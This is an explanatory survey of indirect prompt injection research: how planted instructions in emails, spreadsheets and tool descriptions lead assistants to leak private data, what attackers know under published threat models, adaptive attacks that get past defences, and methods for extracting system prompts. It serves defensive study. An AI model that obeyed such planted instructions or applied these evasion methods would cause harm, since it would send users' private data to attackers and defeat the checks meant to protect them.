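# What attackers are assumed to see in indirect prompt injection

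## How indirect prompt injection works and what an attacker might see

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page, file or other outside content, and software that uses a large language model follows them when it later reads the content for someone else. Researchers call the planted text the payload, or sometimes the trigger. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant and on code-completion tools. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The attack has since spread to the open web. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. It also reports broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not eliminate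 it.

Anyone who builds a defence must make assumptions about what the attacker can observe. A secret marker around untrusted text gives little protection if the attacker can copy it, and a detector is weaker if the attacker can see its verdicts. These assumptions vary considerably between defences, and an ordinary email inbox can illustrate most of them.

### The email example

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains attacks on Google's Gemini models using the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise their unread email.

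The attacker first sends the user an email containing a payload, which is an instruction to the assistant to forward private information to an address the attacker controls. Nothing happens until the user types the request. The application then assembles a prompt, starting with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a description of the tools the model may use, here one to fetch mail and one to send it. Any earlier conversation comes next, followed by the user's request. The model responds with a call to the fetching tool. The application runs the call and adds the retrieved messages, including the attacker's, to the text the model has already read.

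All of this text is in the context window, which is everything the model reads at one time. The model should output a summary next. If the payload works, the model instead calls the mail-sending tool, with the attacker's address in the recipient field and the private information in the body, and the application executes that call as it would any other. The user never asked for an email and may still get the summary afterwards.

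An email body, a spreadsheet cell and the user's instruction all reach the model in a single stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Shaw (2026) describes in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*. Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, such as retrieved documents and tool results. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as material to work on. Training encourages this, but no mechanism in the model guarantees it. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in emails, news articles, tables and code and tested 25 models, all of which followed some of them. GPT-4, the most capable model in that test, followed them 31% of the time, compared with an average of 12%, perhaps because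 a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following planted ones.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. They put the payload in u and read whatever comes back. They can learn from a refusal, a partial answer or an error message, then reword the message and try again within seconds.

In indirect injection, the attacker puts the payload in d and is not a party to the conversation. Greshake and colleagues stressed how much this widens the threat, since an outsider can reach a system without having any interface to it. It also puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because the assistant's reply goes to someone else. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that the attacker also cannot control whether or when an agent reads the planted content.

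The two positions can mix. *AgentVigil* (2025), a method for generating attacks automatically, assumes an attacker who can use the agent like any other customer but learns only whether each attack succeeded. Such an attacker could test attacks on their own account and then send the finished email to a stranger. In other cases the attacker has no account. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, which the security firm Aim Security made public in 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), only authenticated users in the victim's organisation could query the assistant, and the outsider could only send content in and wait.

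### What the sender of the email can see

Before sending anything, the attacker would like to know the model, the system prompt, the defence, the user's request and the private data. The model is often the easiest to learn about. Yi and colleagues assume the attacker knows all the model's public details, including the parameters if the developer has released them. *Neural Exec* (2024) assumes the attacker has full access to an open model but knows almost nothing else. The attacker does not know the user's task or how the application arranges its prompt.

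Attackers usually can't see the wording of the system prompt, but they can easily guess its type, and Damianakis and Psounis assume the attacker knows whether the target is a chatbot, an assistant or an agent. Attackers may know only part of a defence, because companies and researchers publish how defences work but can keep the settings private. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. The organisers told them how each defence worked but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers around untrusted text and the names of the tools.

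An attacker needs little guesswork to predict the user's request when the target is a mail assistant. In the Gemini example, the attacker knows that the user regularly asks for summaries. *TopicAttack* (2025) assumes that the attacker doesn't know the request and knows only the harmless content into which the payload is inserted. The sender of an email always knows that content because they wrote the whole message.

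Private data is what the attacker is after, so the payload has to work without it. Shi and colleagues express this as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the payload x_adv that maximises

E[ A( M(x_user, d_priv, x_adv), d_priv ) ]

where M is the model, x_user is what the user has asked, d_priv is the private data, and A equals 1 if the model's output sends the private data out through the right tool and 0 if it does not. The expectation E runs over all the requests and secrets the attacker might meet, so a single payload has to serve for all of them. The attacker does not know how real requests and secrets are distributed and must practise on invented ones. The Gemini team generated 2,000 artificial conversations for each attack scenario, each containing its own passport number, social security number or password-reset token. Ignorance of the secret turned out to be a weak obstacle.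 Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of three automated methods found a payload that worked on more than 70% of unseen test conversations in every setting, although the public product had further safeguards around the model.

The sender normally sees nothing while the assistant is reading the email. The other messages in the inbox, the model's tool calls, the result of any detector and the summary are visible only to the user or the operator of the service.

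Afterwards, the attacker sees only what arrives somewhere they are watching, such as a forwarded message in their mailbox. In EchoLeak, the assistant put the stolen data into the web address of an image, the victim's software fetched the image automatically, and the attacker could read the data in a server log. An attacker can also see more of the result than the victim does. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail, the request came from the provider's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the victim's browser and their company's monitoring might therefore hold no record of it.

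When nothing happens, it is much harder for the attacker to tell why. The assistant may never have fetched the email, a filter may have caught it, or the model may have read the payload and ignored it. In the first phase of the contest, participants submitted about 371,000 emails, of which the assistant retrieved 362,000. The defences missed 180,000 of those, but only 7,200 of the undetected emails triggered the mail-sending tool, and about 3,000, less than 1% of the total, did so with the right recipient and content. Participants received feedback on each of these objectives, but a real attacker would have learned nothing from nearly all of the failures.

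### The attacker's view and the payload's view

A payload can make use of information the attacker has never seen. The attacker sees only what a person can observe before, during and after the attack, but the model following the payload can read and act on everything in its context window, including the system prompt, the user's request and everyone else's email. For example, an attacker who has never seen the system prompt can still write a payload that refers to it.

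In the hardest retrieval level of LLMail-Inject, participants had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast that appeared in a different email. They could describe the forecast without knowing the figure, because the model had both emails in the same context window.

Payloads can also depend on a user request that the sender has not seen. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice with a planted instruction that applies only if the user asks the assistant to pay it. The sender does not need to know the request in advance because the model reads it together with the condition. The paper also describes a demonstrated attack on a command-line application. The payload was in one cell of a spreadsheet, took effect when the user asked about a particular customer, and drew information from the other rows.

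The same reasoning applies to secrets that a defence places in the prompt. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) examined detectors that put a random key into an instruction to a model and then append the suspicious text. They argue that the key is not really hidden, because it shares a context window with the payload. The attacker needs to know that such a key exists, but not what its value is.

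The payload can use only what is in the model's context window, which excludes a key kept in ordinary program code or in a second model's separate prompt. The attacker doesn't see what the model reads unless some outward action sends it to them. And because the attacker writes the email in advance, they can refer to a random string they have never seen but can't type it out. Whether a secret protects against an attack therefore depends on whether the attacker needs the string itself or only a way to refer to it.

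### Four kinds of defence

Developers have tried four broad approaches to handling the email in the example. One is spotlighting, a method from Microsoft that marks the emails as untrusted text and tells the model not to follow any instructions in them. Another is to test incoming text with a hidden key. *DataSentinel* (2025) tells a separate model to repeat a random string, which serves as the key, and to ignore the text that follows. It flags the text if the model fails to repeat the string.

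A developer can also put instructions and data in separate channels, either by training the model to follow instructions from only one channel or by using ordinary software around the model to restrict what untrusted data can influence. The last approach is a classifier, a model that checks whether the email contains an attack. Copilot had a classifier at the time of EchoLeak, but the attack email got past it by being worded like a normal request to a human colleague.

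### Measuring success

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the system does what the payload asks. Studies differ over what counts as a success. *MINE* (2026), which proposes a detector, counts an attempt as successful if the model outputs the attacker's chosen text. Shi and colleagues require a correct call to the tool containing the private data, and they report the best payload that each attack method found.

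The definition of a successful attack can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. The ASR was 21.7% when Shaw counted every run in which the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, but 1.2% when Shaw counted only runs in which the agent used that tool with the attacker's arguments. The rates differed because the user's own task often called for the same tool. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 payloads never reached the agent, but the benchmark still counted them as attacks.

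A static attack uses a payload fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack targets that particular defence. Papers use roughly these definitions, but two that report "adaptive" results can assume quite different attackers. In *MINE*, the attacker knows the detection algorithm and all its parameters. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker gets feedback from up to 10 rounds of queries to the defended agent, and sees its responses or the defence's explanations.

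Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a benchmark's static attacks against spotlighting and saw an attack success rate (ASR) as low as 1%. When they used an automated search adapted to the defence, the ASR exceeded 95%. They tested 12 defences, some of them against users trying to bypass a model's safety training, and the adaptive ASR was above 90% for most.

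A low attack success rate on static attacks shows little more than that those particular payloads fail. Shaw found that only one of 43 static attacks succeeded against a recent model, gpt-5.6-terra, with no defence in place. The paper describes the model as robust, but elsewhere warns against treating a low static success rate as evidence of robustness. The 95% figure comes from tests in which Nasr and colleagues gave attackers large computing budgets and repeated access to the target, whereas the sender in the email example may be able to send only one message and get no reply.

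## What published threat models let the attacker know

In a security paper, the threat model sets out what the attacker wants, can change and knows. Most papers on indirect prompt injection agree that the attacker can change outside content but not the system prompt, the user's request or the model. They differ much more over what the attacker knows, which can determine whether a defence appears to work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) remarks that disagreements about a defence's effectiveness are often disagreements about the threat model.

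### Google DeepMind's threat model for Gemini

The formula given with the email example, from the May 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues, measures a payload x_adv by its average success across user requests, x_user, and private data, d_priv. The full version draws these from distributions, P(x_user) and P(d_priv), which describe how often each request and each secret occurs among the people the attacker might reach, so common cases count for more than rare ones. It also includes a function, "combine", which represents how the application puts the request, the private data and the payload into a single prompt for the model M.

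The average is needed because the attacker doesn't know the user's exact request or the whole conversation so far. An attacker who knew both could write a payload for that one case, and it would either work or fail. Otherwise, the attacker has to choose a payload before knowing the case, so the natural measure of a payload is the share of possible cases in which it works. Suppose one payload always works in conversations about travel and never in any others, while a second works in six out of ten conversations of every kind. If a third of conversations are about travel, the second payload is the better choice, though the first would be better against someone the attacker knew to be planning a trip.

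The attacker can't calculate this average without the real distributions, which is why the practice conversations are invented. With N of them, the attacker tries to minimise

L(x_adv) = (1/N) Σ 1[ A( M( combine(x_user(i), d_priv(i), x_adv) ), d_priv(i) ) = 0 ]

where i numbers the conversations, A is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true. L is simply the share of practice conversations in which the payload fails. The team tried each payload on randomly chosen batches of 25 to 50 conversations, so that it would not come to depend on the details of a few, and then measured it on conversations that they had kept aside.

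This procedure shows whether a payload works on new secrets and conversations. It doesn't show how closely invented conversations resemble real ones, because the practice and test conversations came from the same set. Within each scenario, all 2,000 prompts had the same system prompt, user request and type of private data, and only the conversation and the value of the secret varied. The formula averages over unknown requests, but in the experiments the request was in effect known. This is consistent with the paper's stated assumptions, under which the attacker may know the request, some of the tool calls the model might make and the types of data it might retrieve, but never the private data itself.

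Shi and colleagues define two levels of access to the model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's final output. A grey-box attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, or can estimate them. These probabilities are useful because the success measure A is 0 for both a near miss and a hopeless attempt. If a change of wording raises the chance of the desired tool call from one in a million to one in a thousand, a grey-box attacker can tell that the change helped, while a black-box attacker probably sees two identical failures. The grey-box attacker can therefore minimise −(1/N) Σ log p(i), where p(i) is the probability of success in conversation i, which falls gradually as the payload improves.

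Two of the three attack methods the team compared used probabilities. The third, an adaptation of a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), used only outputs. Instead of probabilities, the team measured how many edits would turn the model's response into the desired tool call. TAP generally needed the fewest queries, so hiding the probabilities would not have hindered an attacker much.

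Both levels of access apply while the attacker is preparing the payload, and neither lets the attacker see the victim's conversation. The tests also favour the attacker because the assistant always retrieves the payload and no rate limit or monitoring interrupts the attacker's practice.

### An attacker with few limits

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues assumed a considerably stronger attacker. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and deliberately set aside the question of how much effort this would take. They define three levels of access:

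- A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output.
- A black-box attacker with logits can send any input to the model and receives its output scores.
- A black-box attacker with generation only can send any input but sees just the final text.

At every level the attacker has a large amount of computing power. Nasr and colleagues accept that some defences are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography, but they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours.

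Nasr and colleagues' attacks all follow a four-step loop. The attacker proposes some payloads, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses these to update the method for producing the next batch. The researchers ran the loop in four ways, and what the attacker could see differed in each.

The gradient-based attack needed white-box access and was used against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker was a language model that received the methodology section of the paper describing the defence. It sent a payload, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each test case, and training adjusted its parameters according to the results. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new payloads after reading a selection of earlier ones and the target's responses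 to them, and a second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. When the defence was a detector, the search also received the detector's verdict and confidence score.

The fourth version was a contest with more than 500 human participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the user's task, the action they had to induce, and the agent's reasoning and tool calls live. They learned from an automatic check whether they had succeeded. The organisers replaced the models' names with pseudonyms and did not say whether a defence was active. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the participant had used, which encouraged people to keep shortening payloads that already worked.

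The 12 defences fall into four groups:

| Approach | Defences |
|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching (which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text), RPO |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Information hidden from the attacker | DataSentinel, MELON |

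Ten of the 12 defences concern prompt injection, while the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from bypassing a model's safety training. Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the ten on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, messaging and travel tasks. They left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their chosen scenarios. Their conclusion that defences generally break under adaptive attack therefore doesn't cover defences of that kind.

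Their success rates also measure something different from the Gemini figures. On AgentDojo, the search targeted one scenario at a time and succeeded if it found a working payload within 800 queries, so a rate of 95% means it succeeded in 95% of scenarios. The Gemini rate is the share of unseen conversations in which a single payload worked. That is a harder test of the payload, and it is closer to the situation of an attacker who sends the same email to many strangers.

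At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The human figure combines the efforts of up to several hundred people. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Participants didn't know the model's name or whether they faced a defence, but they could see the agent's reasoning live, which an outside attacker normally could not.

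Tests on MELON give some idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search for a working payload succeeded in 76% of scenarios without explicit knowledge of MELON, and in 95% when the model writing the payloads had full knowledge of MELON's paper and implementation. Most of the attacker's success in this case came from trying payloads and seeing the results.

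### MINE's hidden settings

In the standard threat model in *MINE*, which the paper calls grey-box, the attacker knows the system's architecture but not the defence's settings. The Gemini paper uses the same term to refer to output probabilities.

MINE filters retrieved text before the model reads it. It divides the text into spans of at least 50 characters, and a program called an encoder turns each span, and the user's question, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. MINE then looks for the subset of spans C' that maximises

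MI(e_q, e_C') − α Var(C')

where e_q is the embedding of the question and e_C' is the average embedding of the chosen spans, scaled to length 1. MI stands for mutual information, which MINE calculates as −½ log(1 − s²), where s is the similarity between the two embeddings. It is high when the spans are about the same subject as the question. Var is the average squared distance of the spans from their shared centre, and α sets how heavily MINE penalises spans that are unlike the rest. Trying every subset would take too long, so MINE approximates the answer by giving each span a weight, adjusting the weights step by step and keeping the spans with the highest. A planted instruction on an unrelated subject should get a low weight and drop out, even though MINE never tries to recognise an attack.

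The attacker in the standard model does not know how many spans MINE keeps, which encoder it uses, or the value of α. Five kinds of static attack on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded against MINE an average of 0.55% of the time on short texts and 0.43% on long ones, which averaged about 4,000 words. The paper's adaptive attacker, who knows all of these settings, succeeded 4.76% of the time on short texts and 23.20% on long ones. Without a defence, the same attack succeeded 90.20% of the time on short texts and 98.85% on long ones. With MINE, the model's accuracy on long texts fell from 89.25% under static attacks to 65.13% under the adaptive attack.

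The attack changed in other ways too, so the rise from 0.43% to 23.20% does not measure the value of knowing the settings alone. The informed attacker surrounded the instruction with material on the same subject as the document and made the whole passage a single span, which MINE had to keep or discard as a unit. The attacker also planted one such passage at each end of the document, which gave the attack two chances of getting through. Someone who knew MINE's general method but none of its settings could have thought of both tricks. The five static attacks did not use even the knowledge that the standard model allows. The comparison therefore mostly measures the difference between ready-made attacks and one designed for the target, and it does not establish how much protection the hidden settings give.

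### When "white-box" describes the defender

In the paper that introduced the BIPIA benchmark, Yi and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the defender's access to the model. Their black-box defences are for developers who can't access the model's parameters and can change only the prompt, such as by adding examples or moving the outside content to an earlier turn of the conversation. Their white-box defence is for developers who can modify and retrain the model.

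The attacker knows the same things in both settings: the model's public details and perhaps those of an open-source application. The paper reports that its white-box defence reduces attack success to nearly zero on a benchmark with a fixed collection of planted instructions. The test instructions are of different types from those in training, but nobody optimised them against the defended model. The result therefore doesn't show that the defence withstands an attacker with full access to the model, which is what "white-box" would ordinarily suggest.

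### Comparing what attackers can see

Labels such as "grey-box" combine several kinds of knowledge that an attacker can have separately. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats access to the model and knowledge of the user's task as independent. A "single-task" attacker knows the exact task and details of the environment, such as file names and recipients' addresses. A "task-universal" attacker has to write a payload without knowing what the user will ask. Either attacker might have the model's parameters or only be able to query it. In these terms, the search by Nasr and colleagues produced single-task payloads, while the formula for Gemini describes a task-universal attacker.

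Some papers assume the attacker knows almost everything. *SecInfer* (2025), which proposes a defence, assumes knowledge of the user's instruction, the data, the parameters of the models involved and the defence's algorithms. This attacker doesn't need to average over possible requests and data, because it knows both. *RedVisor* (2026) gives the attacker all the model's parameters, including those of the small added component that provides the defence. The attacker in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) has the defence's source code, its detectors' alarm thresholds and its published test results.

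Researchers who build a benchmark know everything in it, but *On Task, Off Track* (2026) distinguishes what they know from what they give the program that writes the payloads. The program receives the user's request, the relevant context, an example of an acceptable result and the criteria for judging success, along with tool descriptions when the target is an agent. That is far more than the sender of an email would have. However, the attacker can only add text at one designated place and cannot edit or delete what is already there.

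The threat model in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) separately specifies what the attacker can observe during an attack. The weakest observer sees only the agent's permitted tool calls. A second also sees when each step happens, as someone timing the agent's replies would. The third sees which requests the security monitor refuses, perhaps from an error message or a log. The paper excludes tools whose replies the attacker could choose after seeing the agent's query, such as a search engine the attacker controls, because the query itself might contain the user's data.

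The table shows what some of these attackers know before the real attack. It includes *TopicAttack*, which makes some of the weakest assumptions, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which makes some of the strongest and attacks models trained to resist injection.

| Threat model | Model | Prompt and defence | User's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TopicAttack* | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nasr and colleagues, human contest | Name unknown, live reasoning and tool calls visible | Presence of a defence unknown | Known |
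| Yi and colleagues | Public details, with parameters if released | Possibly known if the application is open source | Not specified |
| Shi and colleagues | Outputs, sometimes probabilities | Responses of the defended model in adaptive tests | Possibly known, and the same throughout each test |
| *MINE*, standard | System architecture | Defence settings unknown | Not specified |
| *MINE*, adaptive | System architecture | Full algorithm and settings | Not specified |
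| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* | Parameters of open models, queries to hosted ones | Full system design, including prompt templates | Known or unknown, depending on the test |
| Nasr and colleagues, automated attacks | From outputs only to full internals | Varies, and can include the defence's method or a detector's scores | The same throughout each scenario |
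| *May I have your Attention?* | All parameters | All details | Known |
| *SecInfer* | All parameters | Full defence | Known |

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual justification for assuming the attacker knows so much is Kerckhoffs's principle. Writing about military communications in the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In its usual modern form, the principle lets the defender keep only a key secret, because they can replace it quickly if it leaks. A company whose whole design becomes public may need months to build another, and every customer is exposed until it does.

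*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that hiding the design of a well-built system may make its weaknesses harder to find, since attackers first have to work out how it works. The principle is a warning against relying on such secrecy.

A new random string that the application generates for each request could serve as a key in this sense. MINE's settings would make a poor key because the paper used the same α in all its main experiments and an encoder that anyone can download. An attacker could guess the likely values or try a few.

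Kerckhoffs's principle is less helpful about other items in the table. The user's next request and the contents of their inbox are neither part of the design nor a key that the developer can change. A company may keep a model's parameters secret, but it can't replace them as easily as a password. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites Kerckhoffs when it gives the attacker the prompt templates and tool descriptions, and then varies the attacker's access to the model and knowledge of the task. This seems a sensible reading of the principle. Also giving the attacker the user's exact words needs another justification, such as finding the limits of the defence.

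### Do these tests overstate the risk?

Real attackers usually know less than the strongest attackers in these papers, as some of the researchers acknowledge. *May I have your Attention?* calls its assumption that the attacker knows the full prompt "often unrealistic" but keeps it because it represents the strongest possible attack. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) says some earlier work exaggerates what attackers can do, but it objects to their ability to modify the agent's environment at will, not to how much they can see. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attack research has moved from impractical white-box attacks on bare models towards black-box attacks on agents.

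Google's researchers also saw little sophistication in attacks found on the open web, SecurityWeek reported, though malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's scan covered ordinary web pages, so it can't show what attackers email to particular people.

A worst-case success rate is better evidence about the defence than about how often real attacks will succeed. If a search finds a working payload in 95% of scenarios, that doesn't mean 95% of malicious emails will succeed, or even 1%. An attacker has to find the payload without the search's feedback, and the assistant has to retrieve it. But if a search can break the defence in a few hundred queries, the developer is relying on attackers not to make that effort.

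An attacker who knows little about the target can still do harm. In *TopicAttack*, one of the five static attacks in *MINE*, the attacker knows almost nothing about the target. On short texts, the attack succeeded in 97.84% of cases against undefended Llama 3.1 70B, 96.83% against the same model with spotlighting, and 0.14% against MINE. The benchmark put the payload directly into the text that the model read, so these figures don't account for the chance that a real assistant would never retrieve it.

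## How attackers learn the prompt, the defence and the user's task

In the strongest threat models, the attacker knows the system prompt, the details of the defence and the user's exact words. A real attacker has to find these out. They can learn much about the product before contacting a victim, because the same software serves many customers and developers publish a good deal about it. It is harder to find out what a particular user will ask and which documents the assistant will fetch in response.

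### Using the same product

The simplest method is to open an account. A customer of a mail assistant can see which tools it uses, how it formats its answers and what it refuses to do. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, says in its guidance *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that attackers can almost certainly work out many of an application's rules this way, even if they never see the wording of the system prompt. Attackers can also test payloads on their own accounts.

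An account reveals less about how the software reaches a result, because many products show only the final answer or action and hide the model's reasoning and tool calls. The attacker can't see another customer's inbox or requests, and the victim's employer may have given its assistant different instructions and tools. In some cases, as with EchoLeak, an outsider can't open an account.

### Asking the model for its system prompt

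An attacker who wants the wording of the system prompt can ask the model for it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, automated this with a program that chooses among 28 ways of asking. Half of them take a single message and half take a longer conversation. The program gives each method s a score of

r̄_s + c √(ln N / n_s)

where r̄_s is the method's success rate so far, n_s is the number of times the program has used it, N is the total number of attempts and c is a constant. The first term favours methods that have worked on this target, and the second favours methods that the program has hardly tried. The program had 20 attempts per model.

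Zheng and colleagues report that they extracted system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tested, 33 of them with a single direct request. They didn't have most of the real prompts to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts and different methods produced similar answers. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Eleven models named a developer other than the company that made them. The researchers attribute this to training data, so at least some of the extracted text probably didn't come from a system prompt. They graded only 2% of the results as word for word, 29% as detailed paraphrases, and 68% as little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines.

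Tests against known prompts are more informative. They measure the similarity between the embeddings of the extracted and real prompts, where 1 is a perfect match. xAI has published the prompt for its Grok model, and the extracted version scored 0.89. The command-line assistants Gemini CLI and Codex CLI have prompts in their public source code, and the extracted versions scored 0.87 and 0.67 respectively. The researchers also ran a controlled test on four leading models. The average score was 0.72 with no protection, 0.68 when the prompt told the model not to reveal it, and 0.59 when the prompt also described the extraction methods in detail.

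An extracted prompt that scores 0.6 or 0.7 may still be a poor copy. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, used a similar measure but also counted how many of the real prompt's key terms, such as its technical vocabulary and restrictions, appeared in the extracted text. On one smartphone agent, an older extraction method produced text that was 74% similar to the real prompt but contained none of its key terms.

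Li and colleagues' new method recovers the prompt one part at a time. It recovered an average of 31% of the key terms for chatbots running on GPT-4o, and between 4% and 77% for six agents that operate phones, browsers or computers. In preliminary tests, an older method worked less well on long prompts and in applications that showed only the final answer. An instruction not to disclose the prompt reduced the share of key terms the new method recovered from 50% to 15%, though the researchers had not adapted the method to get round the instruction.

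Extraction tends to reveal the product's role, its general rules and some of its tools. It is less reliable for getting exact wording, and a leaked marker is of little use if the application generates a new one for every request.

### Whether the system prompt helps an attacker

OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. They should keep passwords out of it and enforce permissions in ordinary software, not in the model. A leak then won't expose passwords or disable any access check. OWASP argues that the real risk lies in whatever the developer wrongly left to the prompt, not in disclosure itself. But a prompt that contains no secrets could still help an attacker write a better payload.

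Li and colleagues tested injections on chatbots and succeeded 13% of the time without the extracted prompt and 77% with it. The comparison is weak because they also changed the rest of the payload's wording. When they used the output of an extraction method that had recovered only 0.3% of the key terms, the injection still succeeded 41% of the time. Knowledge of the real prompt can hardly explain the increase from 13% to 41%, so the new wording, or simply the added text, must have caused much of it.

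*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison using coding agents, which write and run software for programmers. Its attack puts the payload in a tool description, the text that explains to the model what a tool is for. An agent reads its tool descriptions whatever the user asks, so the attack doesn't depend on the user's request, but the victim must have connected a tool that the attacker controls.

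The attacker looks for the description d that maximises

Σ_k s( Q_k, A_d(Q_k), a )

where Q_k is one of a set of practice requests, A_d(Q_k) is the agent's response when d is among its tool descriptions, and a is the command the attacker wants the agent to run. The score s comes from a second model and ranges from 0, when the response has nothing to do with the command, to 100, when the agent runs it. In each of up to 20 rounds, a language model writes two new descriptions and the search keeps the best so far. The model writing them also reads the agent's internal prompt, which consists of its system prompt and tool definitions. It uses this to imitate the style of the agent's own tools and to work out which rule caused a refusal.

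Xie and colleagues did not have to extract these prompts themselves, because earlier research had leaked some, volunteers maintain public collections of others, and some agents are open source. They used the leaked prompts to simulate five agents, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet, and then varied what the attacker knew. The "related prompt" in the table is a public version that an attacker might find online, similar but not identical to the one in use.

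| Simulated agent | No prompt | Related prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

On average, a related prompt helped the attacker as much as the real one, so a company that rewrites parts of its prompt after a leak may gain little. How much the prompt helped also varied a great deal between agents. Without it, the attack on Cline mostly worked, but the attacks on Trae and Windsurf almost never did.

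These results used two practice requests. With eight, the average success rate rose to 87% in simulation, and the same descriptions succeeded 50% of the time against the real products. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the companies' unpublished defences. An attacker who has the prompt but is wrong about the model loses much of the advantage. When the researchers ran the simulated agents on GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro without redesigning the payload, the average fell to 26%, and for Copilot almost to zero.

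OWASP's advice is still sound, since a developer can't count on keeping the prompt private. But a leaked prompt raised the attack success rate by about 50 percentage points in these agents, so the claim that disclosure is not itself the real risk seems too strong for agents like them. Xie and colleagues tested only tool descriptions, so it is less clear how far this applies to emails and web pages.

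### Reading source code and published defences

An attacker can read an open-source application's code to learn its exact system prompt and tool definitions, how it combines them, and any checks it makes before running a tool. Attackers can also recover prompts from closed products if the company distributes the software to customers. Zheng and colleagues extracted a prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it had a similarity of 0.94 to a version others had recovered by taking apart the published package. Developers of open models also publish the chat templates that separate the system prompt from the user's messages.

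The code doesn't show how a particular company has configured it, what filters run on the company's servers, or any secret that the software generates while running.

Published research also helps attackers. *AgentDojo* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, prints the instructions for one of the defences it tested. Another of the tested defences is a detector from the company ProtectAI that anyone can download. An attacker can run such a detector on their own computer as often as they like without alerting anyone. They still don't know whether the target uses that detector, or how suspicious a text has to be before the target blocks it.

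### Knowing the user's and the model's names

An attacker can often take the user's name from their email address, and a company may advertise which model its product uses. In 2024, the AgentDojo researchers measured how much knowing these two names helps an attacker. Their standard payload pretends to be an important message from the user to the model. They tested it on GPT-4o across 629 combinations of user task and attack, comparing versions with correct names, wrong names and no names. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison for attacks that steal personal data.

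| Names in the payload | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| None, only "the model" and "the user" | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Correct user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

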